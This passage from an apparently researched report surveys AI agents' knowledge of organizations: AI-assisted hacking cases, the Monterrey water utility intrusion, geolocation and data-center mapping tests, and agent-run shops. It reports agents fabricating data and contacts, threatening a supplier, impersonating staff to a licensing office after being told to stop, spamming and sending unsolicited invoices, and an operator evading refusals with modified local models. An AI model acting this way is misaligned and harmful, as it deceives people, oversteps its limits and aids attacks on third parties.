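In another case, a user tried to find the exact make and model of a computer that a high-value target used, and asked for photographs of the target using it. Google does not report whether the attempt succeeded. The user was seeking the same kind of low-visibility information that Paleka and colleagues' agent found about its volunteers.

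### From questions to agents

In February, Google had found a tool whose sellers advertised autonomous agents, but it had no evidence that anyone was using such capabilities in real attacks. By May, it had evidence that a suspected Chinese group had deployed agents against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. One of the agents kept its findings in a knowledge graph and chose its own next steps, roughly as Helicase does when it investigates a supply chain. However, this graph recorded the targets' internet-facing computer systems, not their staff, departments or suppliers. Google does not say whether the group breached either target.

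The cases in the September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) involve more autonomy but even less study of organizations. In the main case, described in SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected criminal broke into an organization's cloud systems, assembled a group of agents and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents dealt with technical problems without an operator. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers considered the campaign significant for its speed and independence rather than its techniques, which were old. The credentials belonged to third parties, and an agent can collect a firm's passwords without knowing who runs it.

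The September report also covers a China-linked espionage group that tried, without success, to build an agent that could observe a target, reason about possible actions and carry out the early technical work by itself.

### Google's February judgment and its later reports

In February, Google judged that neither state-backed hackers nor propagandists had achieved "breakthrough capabilities" that fundamentally change the threat. It never withdrew this judgment outright, but its later reports increasingly weakened it. In May, Google repeated the judgment for propaganda, but in hacking it had for the first time seen criminals planning to exploit a software flaw that it was highly confident an AI model had helped discover. The flaw was unknown to the software's maker.

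The September position is less clear because press accounts differ. According to SiliconANGLE, Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. CyberInsider reports a narrower claim, that no group had yet used AI to find and exploit unknown flaws from start to finish without people. The narrower claim fits better with a passage from the report, quoted in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off*, about systems "making dynamic decisions without the need for human oversight."

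The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, a change in language from the February edition. It describes hackers who increasingly deploy teams of autonomous agents.

From February to September, Google changed its assessment of how much agents do alone, how fast they do it and how well AI finds flaws in software. The November subtitle also refers to agentic activity. None of this concerns how well a model understands an organization. Google has reported that hacking groups ask models about hierarchies and partners, but it has not reported that the answers enabled them to do anything new.

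### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

Agents did most of the work in at least one espionage campaign well before Google reported seeing them in use. In September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the group manipulated Anthropic's coding agent into trying to infiltrate roughly 30 targets around the world. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the attempts succeeded in a small number of cases.

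People chose the targets. According to Anthropic, they then stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per intrusion, while Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. AI CERTs repeats the 90% figure and notes that some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation. Even if the percentage is right, it is an odd measure of who did the thinking, because choosing which ministry or company to spy on counts as one step, while an agent performs hundreds of small ones.

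Anthropic also reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Unlike the invented credentials, the public information was real, but Claude misjudged its value. An agent needs to judge value correctly to decide which facts about an organization matter.

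In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later compared this group with other accounts that Anthropic had banned. They gave it the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. They thought the group stood out because its agent linked many stages of the attack and decided along the way what to do and which data to take. The group compromised targets in several countries, including governments and critical infrastructure.

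### Agents that read public pages on a schedule

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of hacker the company investigated. In one case, which comes close to ordinary open-source intelligence, a group of Chinese-speaking operators ran thirteen agents on a schedule to find and download material from chosen websites. The material included social media accounts and publicly accessible pages of the US military and government, such as contract postings. A second process summarized and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report and sent digests to a portal.

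The system seems to have worked more like a press-clipping service than an investigator, although a reader who follows contract postings for months could learn a good deal about an institution. Anthropic does not describe the agents answering multi-hop questions and gives no example of a digest.

It is also unclear whether anyone acted on the digests. The group targeted roughly fifty organizations in all. Anthropic writes that the group's agents aimed at targets worldwide, but that the operators focused their own hands-on work exclusively on victims in China. That would mean the material on the US military did not lead to a break-in, though someone may have read it for other purposes. However, Anthropic also writes in the same report that the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency, which seems to conflict with the exclusive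 focus on China. Perhaps the agents did that without much human involvement.

A Russian group in the same report used AI to gather information from public sources and build lists of people to target with phishing. Its planning, reconnaissance and live operations covered more than 20 organizations, mostly government, defense and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and it stole mail records from at least eight organizations. The public research probably contributed to some of these thefts, but Anthropic doesn't trace any stolen mailbox to a particular list. The February case in which a group targeted every account it had looked for is therefore better evidence of a direct link between research and action, although its outcome is unknown.

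The Russian group also learned about a supply chain by stealing the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spending several days taking it apart. This revealed the system's hardware components, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. The kit showed directly the kind of supply relationships that Long and colleagues' agents had to infer from public sources such as trade news and filings.

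Criminals in Anthropic's report relied on inside information even more heavily. Many of them did not understand the organization they had broken into and left the model to find the valuable data. The figures from Guru and colleagues are consistent with this. Between the first and second halves of their study, observations of phishing fell by 8.6%, while observations of account discovery, in which someone already inside a network finds out which accounts exist, rose by 8.9%. If an agent can learn an organization's structure quickly once inside, a hacker has less reason to research it thoroughly beforehand.

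### One operator and twelve agents

*BOSSAI*, which the security company Acronis published on 4 November 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of how an attacker used AI agents. A single operator in Taiwan built a system of twelve agents with separate but overlapping roles. Some built and maintained the infrastructure, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. The operator used the system against hundreds of organizations in eleven countries, including emergency services, banks, universities, military systems and gambling sites. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers and the theft of medical and personal data, but it didn't say how many of the hundreds of targets were breached.

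The operator probably knew little about most of these organizations. Acronis found no clear goal beyond compromising as many as possible, presumably for money, though it also calls the campaigns espionage. Someone who tries hundreds of organizations can move on whenever one is hard to compromise, so they don't need to know who makes the decisions in any of them. Agents reduced the work this approach takes, just as they reduced the work of compiling dossiers on unremarkable people.

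The agents also had to judge which targets were worth pursuing, and they did not always choose as the operator would have wanted. The operator had given them a great deal of autonomy and told them not to ask for guidance. They then passed over several potentially lucrative targets, including a Honduran military base, because they considered them out of scope, which Acronis finds ironic. The agents may have misjudged the base's importance, or they may have understood it and applied their instructions too literally.

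Much of the operator's trouble came from the models. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them, and several responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. Openly available Chinese models also refused, and their responses included lectures on the law. The operator resorted to locally run models that had been modified not to refuse, but these were less capable and short of computing power. The agents made frequent mistakes, sometimes invented findings, and produced more material than one person could easily handle.

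### How much the reports prove

AI companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues studied a larger set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, but they chose accounts for which the company had enough detail to classify the activity. Of these accounts, 80% had misused Anthropic's coding agent. That figure may be too high for misuse in general, because a long agent task probably leaves a fuller record than a short chat, which would make those accounts more likely to be included.

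The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also believe that the users changed, because more of them asked for help with work inside networks they had already entered.

Each company also sees only part of a group's work. The Chinese group that studied separatists used other AI systems besides Gemini, so Google may have missed the group's best or worst research. In February 2026, Google had still seen no agentic capabilities in real attacks, three months after Anthropic described a whole campaign that relied on them. Both statements can be true if each company was reporting mainly what it could observe itself.

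The companies publish summaries and a few sample prompts, but seldom a conversation that includes the model's answers. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a departmental hierarchy was correct, whereas the volunteers in the staff-profiling study could check their own dossiers. The reports also do not show what a group would have found without AI. Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, but there is no version of the same campaign without the model to compare against. Hacking groups studied their targets long before language models, and the North Korean group could have looked up salaries with an ordinary search engine.

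Commercial interests affect how the reports present their findings. Google announced its November findings in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which describes both the shift to autonomous attacks and how the company's own security product defends against them. Acronis also sells security products. Anthropic sells the model that the attackers misused, and gains from appearing both capable and vigilant. This is no reason to dismiss the reports, especially where they include details that don't help sales. Acronis, for example, describes agents that failed and models that refused, and Google played down the threat in February.

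News coverage tends to simplify these cases. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* makes the Chinese-speaking group's search for software flaws look more like the work of amateurs than Anthropic's report does. The article attributes the search to two undergraduates. Anthropic identified two of the operators as students, but it describes a team with several parallel projects, and one of the two students had already interned at a security company.

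These reports cover state-backed hackers working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, partly because the companies that publish the reports are American or sell to Western customers and have little reason to expose friendly governments. Intelligence agencies disclose little about how they use language models. An agency could also combine an agent's findings with intercepted messages and informants' reports, which would make the result more useful and harder for outsiders to evaluate. The published cases are therefore very weak evidence of what the best-equipped users can learn about an organization.

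AI companies may also be seeing less of the groups' research. The operator in Taiwan ended up using local models, whose prompts no AI company could read. According to SiliconANGLE, Google suspects that a China-linked group has been running openly available models inside cloud systems it broke into, keeping its prompts away from commercial monitoring. If capable groups move their research to such models, they will disappear from AI companies' reports, which now provide most of the evidence, and a decline in reported cases would not mean that the research had stopped.

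## Facilities and infrastructure: the Monterrey water utility and tests of locating sites

A hacking campaign in Mexico is better documented than most cases of AI misuse because researchers outside the AI companies recovered much of the hacker's working material. During the campaign, Claude judged which part of the Monterrey water utility mattered most. The judgment was sound, but Claude made it from inside the utility's network, so it doesn't show how well AI can find and describe facilities from the outside. The evidence on that comes from tests with photographs and a large project to map data centers.

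### The intrusion in Monterrey

In February 2026, the Israeli startup Gambit Security found publicly accessible records of a hacking campaign against Mexican public bodies that had begun in December. The records contained extensive conversations with Claude, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The victims included the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Gambit asked Dragos, which specializes in securing industrial equipment, to examine that part of the campaign.

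Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* lists eleven government organizations as victims in addition to the utility. Among the bodies that Gambit named, the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems, and the national electoral institute said it had found no breach. The utility made no immediate comment.

Dragos analyzed more than 350 recovered artifacts, most of them scripts that AI had written for the attack. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the work was split between the hacker and two commercial models. Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and revised them when they failed. OpenAI's GPT models processed the data that came back into structured reports in Spanish. The hacker set the tasks and passed on what had worked. OpenAI, however, said that its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. Both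 accounts could be true if requests to sort data looked harmless, but Gambit says that ChatGPT also advised on the intrusion, which is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement. OpenAI and Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

The hacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that connects the office network to the utility's industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the hacker had not asked Claude to look for one. Claude classified the server as valuable because of its relevance to critical national infrastructure and recommended it as a priority. According to Dragos, Claude found the server within hours of the hacker entering the network.

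Claude then tried to get into the system and failed. The hacker gave up and went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone reached the control systems or learned anything about how the utility was operating.

### What Claude knew and where it came from

Claude saw the server only because the hacker had already broken into the utility's internal network, which no search engine covers, so this was not open-source research. In this respect, the case is more like DRBench, where agents received or searched a company's internal files, than the studies in which agents started with a name and the open web.

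Agents with ordinary research tasks may also try to reach unpublished material. In *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, Smalley (2026) writes that a forensics startup reported such attempts on institutions' websites by OpenAI agents that had apparently been sent to collect public statistics. No outside expert had confirmed the startup's report at the time.

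In the Monterrey case, Claude also used information from outside the utility. It had general knowledge of what such a server is for, presumably from training, and it read the manufacturer's public documentation. The hacker seems to have lacked this knowledge, and Dragos writes that "the AI provided it." Claude's main contribution was noticing the server. An engineer at any water utility would have recognized it at once, and the hacker could have learned what it was in a few minutes by searching for the product's name, but had no reason to do so while looking for government identities and tax records.

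In *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, written for an American association that shares security warnings among water utilities, Snow (2026) concludes that AI increases the number of people who could attack such systems. That seems right, since many more hackers can break into an office network than know anything about pumps. Dragos says a person working by hand would usually take considerably longer to map and rank the machines in a network, but nobody timed a person doing this, so the case has no human baseline.

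### Whether this was operational institutional knowledge

Operational institutional knowledge includes knowing what depends on what. Without a hint from the hacker, Claude worked out that a large city's water and drainage rely on control systems and that this server was a possible way to reach them. Industrial security specialists who later reviewed this judgment agreed with it. The judgment also led the hacker to go after a system that nobody had asked about.

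The counterargument is that Claude knew about water utilities in general but rather little about this one. Its reasoning would have applied to almost any water utility. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that Claude knew which pumps or valves lay behind the server, whether staff could run them by hand, or who would notice a problem. Dragos cautiously describes the server's importance in terms of its "potential proximity" to the utility's operations. Someone trying to predict how the utility would respond to a failure would have learned almost nothing from Claude's assessment.

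It is also unclear how selective Claude was. According to Claims Journal, Gambit counted thousands of reports in which AI told the hacker which internal targets to attack next. If Claude called many systems valuable, being right about one is less impressive. Claude had already overrated some of its findings in the 2025 espionage campaign. Measuring its judgment would require the full list of what it recommended in Monterrey and an engineer's ranking of the same machines, neither of which is public.

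On balance, the case shows one component of operational institutional knowledge, a correct guess about what an organization depends on, without the details that would make the guess useful. Such guesses are easy to make because the same reasoning applies across organizations. For example, an agent that learned from a job advertisement that Tarn & Loveday, an invented jam maker, runs a single steam boiler could infer that cooking stops when the boiler does, even though nobody had written that about the company. Leaving documents about a particular utility out of a model's training data would not prevent such inferences, since they rest on ordinary engineering knowledge.

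After obtaining some government identities, the hacker also asked Claude which other agencies and systems held more of them. A good answer requires knowing which office keeps which records, and much of that information is public in most countries. Gambit took the questions as a sign that some of the break-ins were opportunistic. It has not said how often Claude's answers were right.

Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that utilities need such monitoring. It also reports, without any such interest, that current models add no new capabilities specific to industrial systems and that it does not see autonomous AI attacks on infrastructure in its investigations.

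### Locating a place from a photograph

Researching a site from the outside starts with finding it. When a photograph is the only clue, investigators geolocate it, or work out where it was taken, from details such as road signs, plants and building styles. Bellingcat, an organization that investigates with public sources, has tested how well AI does this. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, reprinted by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), describes two rounds of tests from the summer of 2025. The photographs were the Bellingcat staff's own holiday pictures, taken on every continent, some with recognizable landmarks and some without. The AI tools did all the locating, and the staff, who knew the right answers, scored each reply from 0 (no attempt) to 10 (an accurate and specific place, such as a neighbourhood or a trail).

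In June, OpenAI's o4-mini-high was best at locating 25 photographs, and the image search tool Google Lens beat most other models. In August, Bellingcat dropped five pictures it had already published and tested 24 models on the other 20. Google's AI Mode came first, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, did considerably worse than o4-mini-high had. One picture showed a beach hotel at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Only AI Mode named Noordwijk. Most older models got the country right but not the town, and many chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. Two versions of GPT-5 placed the beach in France.

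Most of the models invented something at some point, and even the best sometimes confidently gave a wrong location. Twenty photographs are too few to rank models with similar scores, and a score out of ten doesn't show how many kilometres off an answer was. Bellingcat also didn't have an investigator try to locate the same photographs without knowing the answers.

People at Bellingcat still find the models useful. Foeke Postma, who ran the tests, told Columbia Journalism Review that models sometimes pick out features he might not immediately recognize (*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*). Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, compared the change to "the difference between a hand whisk and an electric whisk", and added that someone still has to check the result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

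Other tests measure the distance between the guess and the true location. *SpotAgent* (2026), a paper on a geolocation agent, compares existing methods on a standard set of photographs:

| Method | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 750 km | Within 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G3 | 16.7% | 40.9% | 55.6% | 71.2% | 84.7% |
| Img2Loc | 15.3% | 39.8% | 53.6% | 69.7% | 82.8% |
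| PIGEON | 11.3% | 36.7% | 53.8% | 72.4% | 85.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.0% | 25.5% | 43.7% | 64.3% | 77.9% |

The widest distance is roughly that from London to Istanbul, so an answer can count as correct at that distance and still be useless for finding a factory. Even the narrowest leaves a circle of about three square kilometres, which in a town contains many buildings. The first three methods are specialized systems from 2024, and the last is a small general-purpose model. Larger general-purpose models do better. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that they often match or exceed specialized systems without any training for the task.

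Memory is a problem here too, because a model may have seen a famous test photograph with its location. Bellingcat avoided this by using unpublished holiday pictures. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on images that appear in no public dataset, and they note that such tests are rare.

Players of GeoGuessr, an online game about locating random Google Street View images, provide an unusually strong human baseline. Georgia Tech recruited the game's reigning world champion to help test AI models. The models came close to the best players at locating images but had trouble explaining their answers. Investigators need those explanations to check a location. If the explanation for placing a warehouse in Slovakia is the shape of the electricity poles, an investigator can look at the poles. With only coordinates, they would have little to start from.

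*GeoGuesser Bench* (November 2026), the newest of these tests, lets agents move around in the street scenes. The best of the 23 agents did worse than an expert. Many failures occurred because agents declined to answer or used up their permitted steps without choosing a place, rather than because they misread the scene. Web research agents more often stop too soon, so agents seem to have a general weakness in judging when to stop. All 23 agents also had difficulty finding and counting objects. This matters for estimating the size of a data center, which researchers do in large part by counting objects in images, though it would hardly matter for most photographs.

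### Mapping data centers

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the development of AI, keeps a public database of large AI data centers. The database is the most thorough published example of people and AI tools locating facilities together, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* outlines who does what. The team learns of new sites from company announcements, news, social media and other databases, and sometimes finds one by chance while looking at another. AI tools search for construction permits in local government databases, company statements, and precise addresses when the team knows only the town or county. People examine the satellite images, identify the buildings and count the equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, the team vets every data point.

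The AI tools seem to help most when searching published satellite images doesn't turn up a site. In those cases, using the tools to search for documents often yields a more precise address. Language models are well suited to this, since a permit is an obscure document that contains an ordinary street address. However, Epoch AI doesn't report how often the tools found the right permit, how often they produced a wrong one, or how many hours they saved.

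In November 2025, the database included an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 it included 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and on 3 December it included 46%. It is unknown how much of this growth came from better AI tools and how much from more staff time.

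These percentages are useful because they estimate how much is missing, which the supply-chain studies mostly couldn't do. Epoch AI compares the capacity it has found with an independent estimate of how many AI chips manufacturers have sold. The comparison is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%, and it measures computing capacity, not the number of sites. The team looks for the largest sites first and acknowledges that many data centers under 100 megawatts may be so obscure that no one has mentioned them.

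For the sites it does find, Epoch AI estimates electrical power mainly from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the power that computers use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, the team counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and its formula gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the capacity as a water flow rate, which converts to about 212 megawatts. In the cases with a figure to compare against, the estimates fall between 77% and 118% of that figure. But the team adjusted the formula using these same cases, so the range probably makes the formula look more accurate than it is. A further analysis suggests that about 80% of estimates of a site's computing power supply will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

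People made both the estimates and the errors in them. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the team mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. That made the mistake easy to notice, but a similar one that gave a figure 30% too high might have stayed in the database until a better document appeared.

Other work divides the labour similarly. *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval* (2026) presents a three-agent system that turns a plain-language request into an order for satellite images and leaves the interpretation to human experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, so that skill still rests with the analysts. It also mentions that the company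 SemiAnalysis sells its own model of data centers to businesses, which indicates that clients already pay for this kind of knowledge.

No published study appears to measure how well AI agents map infrastructure on their own. The photograph tests measure a single skill, mostly on non-industrial scenes, and Epoch AI's accuracy figures are for a team of people using AI tools. Epoch AI's database could supply the ground truth for such a test. Researchers could give an agent a company's name, ask for its data centers and their capacity, and compare the answers with the team's vetted but unpublished entries. The agent could not find these entries online, and the hours the team spent on them would serve as the human baseline.

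### Finding a site and understanding its role

A complete map of sites would still leave out much of what someone needs to know about them. Epoch AI writes that even with a perfect analysis of a data center, it sometimes doesn't know who uses the site or how much of it they use. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the arrangement for any one building is often secret. An observer who can count the fans on the roof may still not know whether the computers underneath train a new model, answer customers' questions or do both. An image of the site also doesn't show what would happen if it closed for a week, because the tenant may have spare capacity elsewhere.

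In Monterrey, by contrast, Claude recognized what the server was for but knew little about the physical plant behind it. To predict the effects of a failure, someone would have needed to know both, as well as the utility's plans for coping without the system. The lithium graph in the Helicase study has a similar gap, since it names four Tesla factories but does not show which could replace another.

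A site's role is harder to learn from public sources than its location because it depends on the company's alternatives, which leave few traces until the company has to use them. Permits describe what a company intends to build, and plans change. Satellite images show activity but not its purpose. Tarn & Loveday's accounts show that the company bought a second kitchen in Kelby, and an aerial photograph would show its roof and loading yard. Neither would show whether Kelby makes the whole range or only the marmalade, or whether the old kitchen could take over if Kelby flooded. An agent might get closer by reading job advertisements. If Kelby is hiring a night shift and the old kitchen hasn't advertised a post in two years, Kelby probably does most of the cooking. That would still be a guess, and less reliable than asking a driver who delivers jars to both kitchens.

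## Dealing with suppliers: the Project Vend shop

An agent that runs a shop has to find suppliers and get workable terms from them. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude quickly found suppliers for odd requests. The shop lost money at first because Claude set prices badly and gave in to customers, but it did better in a second phase. Since then, newer agents have run a store, a café and more than twenty online businesses, mostly at a loss.

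### The shop and its tools

Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, which lasted about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, change prices and exchange messages with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

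Claudius's tool for emailing wholesalers could not send real emails. Instead, Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The first phase therefore hardly tested whether Claudius could deal with suppliers, though it did test whether the agent could find them. A real wholesaler might have ignored a shop the size of a refrigerator or insisted on a minimum order, but Andon Labs was running the experiment and had good reason to reply.

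### Good at finding, bad at pricing

Finding suppliers was one of the few things Claudius did well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it soon found two sellers of typically Dutch products. Anthropic says Claudius found suppliers for many other specialty items, but doesn't give a success rate.

The shop's steepest loss came from tungsten cubes. One employee jokingly asked for one, and others then wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without research, bought a lot of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this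 out.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On 31 March it referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service, and it later claimed to have signed the original contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. A supplier can easily correct a wrong phone number, but it might well drop a customer who made threats over an imaginary conversation. Andon Labs was also the outside firm Claudius had the best chance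 to get to know.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the following months, in which the shop expanded to New York and London. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had a database for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, and could always see what it had paid for each item. It could use a web browser to check prices and delivery times and compare suppliers, and payment links to collect money before placing an order. Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time of any new product before answering a request. As the phase went on, loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

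Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on requests for leniency towards customers. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many of these requests as it refused, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. In one message it said the shop was $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 revenue target, although its own figures give $12,350.80. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite this manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

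The shop's improvement can't be traced to a single cause, because models, tools and instructions changed at overlapping times and Anthropic never tested them separately. The employees who were its customers also grew tired of pressing for deals. Tungsten cubes became easier to sell at a profit partly because Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them itself.

Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes and says the research tools helped a lot. That is plausible, because the checks prevented one of the worst mistakes of the first phase, quoting a price without knowing the cost. The newer models may have followed the checks more reliably than Sonnet 3.7 would have, but they remained easy to fool.

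### Whom to trust

An engineer asked the shop to lock in a price in the summer or autumn for a large amount of onions in January. Cash found two wholesalers and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. Another employee then explained that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract. The agents had found suppliers and a plausible price but hadn't checked whether the deal was legal.

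Claudius also lost track of who was in charge of its own business. During a vote on a name for the new manager, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of Anthropic had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius believed this and announced that Mihir was the elected chief executive, so the people running the experiment had to step in. Knowing who makes decisions is part of operational institutional knowledge, and Claudius got this wrong about the organization it worked in every day because someone told it something false.

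People still approved every purchase, because Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers. This protected the shop from a mistake that another model made in *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' simulation of running a vending machine business for a year. Agents in the simulation must negotiate with suppliers, some of them adversarial (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). According to dvmblog (2026), GPT-5.1 paid fraudulent suppliers in advance and greatly overpaid for cans of soda.

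The simulated business stays the same, so it shows the effect of better models more clearly than Project Vend does. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance at $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol at $9,619. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's result. Nobody has made that much, so the estimate is a rough target, not a human baseline.

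### Real suppliers in San Francisco and Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store run by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000 and a three-year lease, and Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that it had authority over supplier contracts. Luna asked some real suppliers for prints to sell and for catering at the opening, but Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Luna did not tell them at the outset that it was an AI.

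In *On Running a Real Business*, its own account after 13 days, the agent Luna reports building relationships with local artists and agreeing consignment deals, under which a shop pays only for what it sells. Luna also mentions vendors who stopped replying. The account needs checking, because Claudius had described contacts who did not exist. The consignment deals are at least plausible, since a store on a busy street gave local artists somewhere to show their work.

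Luna also placed large, unnecessary orders. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarizes an SFGate article, described a store with no customers that was losing money fast.

Mona, the Google Gemini agent in charge of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, had similar trouble. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' report that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, to stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling. Mona evidently knew where to buy eggs but did not know, or did not consider, what its staff could cook. By May, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its money left, according to the Associated Press (2026).

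Mona also wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, because it expected officials to answer a person sooner. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that after someone told Mona to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. Its guess about the officials may have been right, but the guess was of little use without better judgment, because an applicant that lies to a licensing office risks losing the licence.

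Buyers learn much of what they need to know about a supplier by dealing with it. Suppose Tarn & Loveday, the invented jam maker, needs lids before the strawberry season. An agent could find a lid maker's address, its price list and the name of its sales manager within minutes. It would not learn from these that the lid maker serves its oldest customers first in May, or that the sales manager ignores emails but answers the phone. A human buyer would learn this over a few orders and remember it.

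Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of the first phase, and these problems persisted into the summer of 2026. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy it had written. An agent that forgets its own rules may also forget how a supplier likes to do business, unless the software around it retrieves the relevant note when it is needed.

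### 2,797 emails and no customers

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in the summer of 2026 in which seven agents, each on a different model, could write to anyone they liked. Each agent received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. Together they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing, apart from $5 that one of them paid itself. Their combined bank balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740, and running the models cost about $2,800 more.

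Grok 4.5 set up a résumé-rewriting service. It collected 373 email addresses from a thread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where people advertise that they are looking for work, and offered them a free check and a paid rewrite. It gathered about 780 such addresses in all. The replies included "stop spamming me", and one recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Grok had correctly identified people who were looking for work, but they had posted their addresses to hear from employers, not to receive repeated sales emails.

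Qwen 3.8 reviewed public software projects and emailed their owners a free report. When it reached its sending limit, it bought a subscription to another email service, which blocked it after 113 messages. The payment company Stripe delivers its invoices by email, so Qwen then used it to send 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. Qwen had considered whether uninvited invoices were too aggressive and decided they were a legitimate sales method. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Qwen had one success, when a software developer publicly recommended the service in return for a free review.

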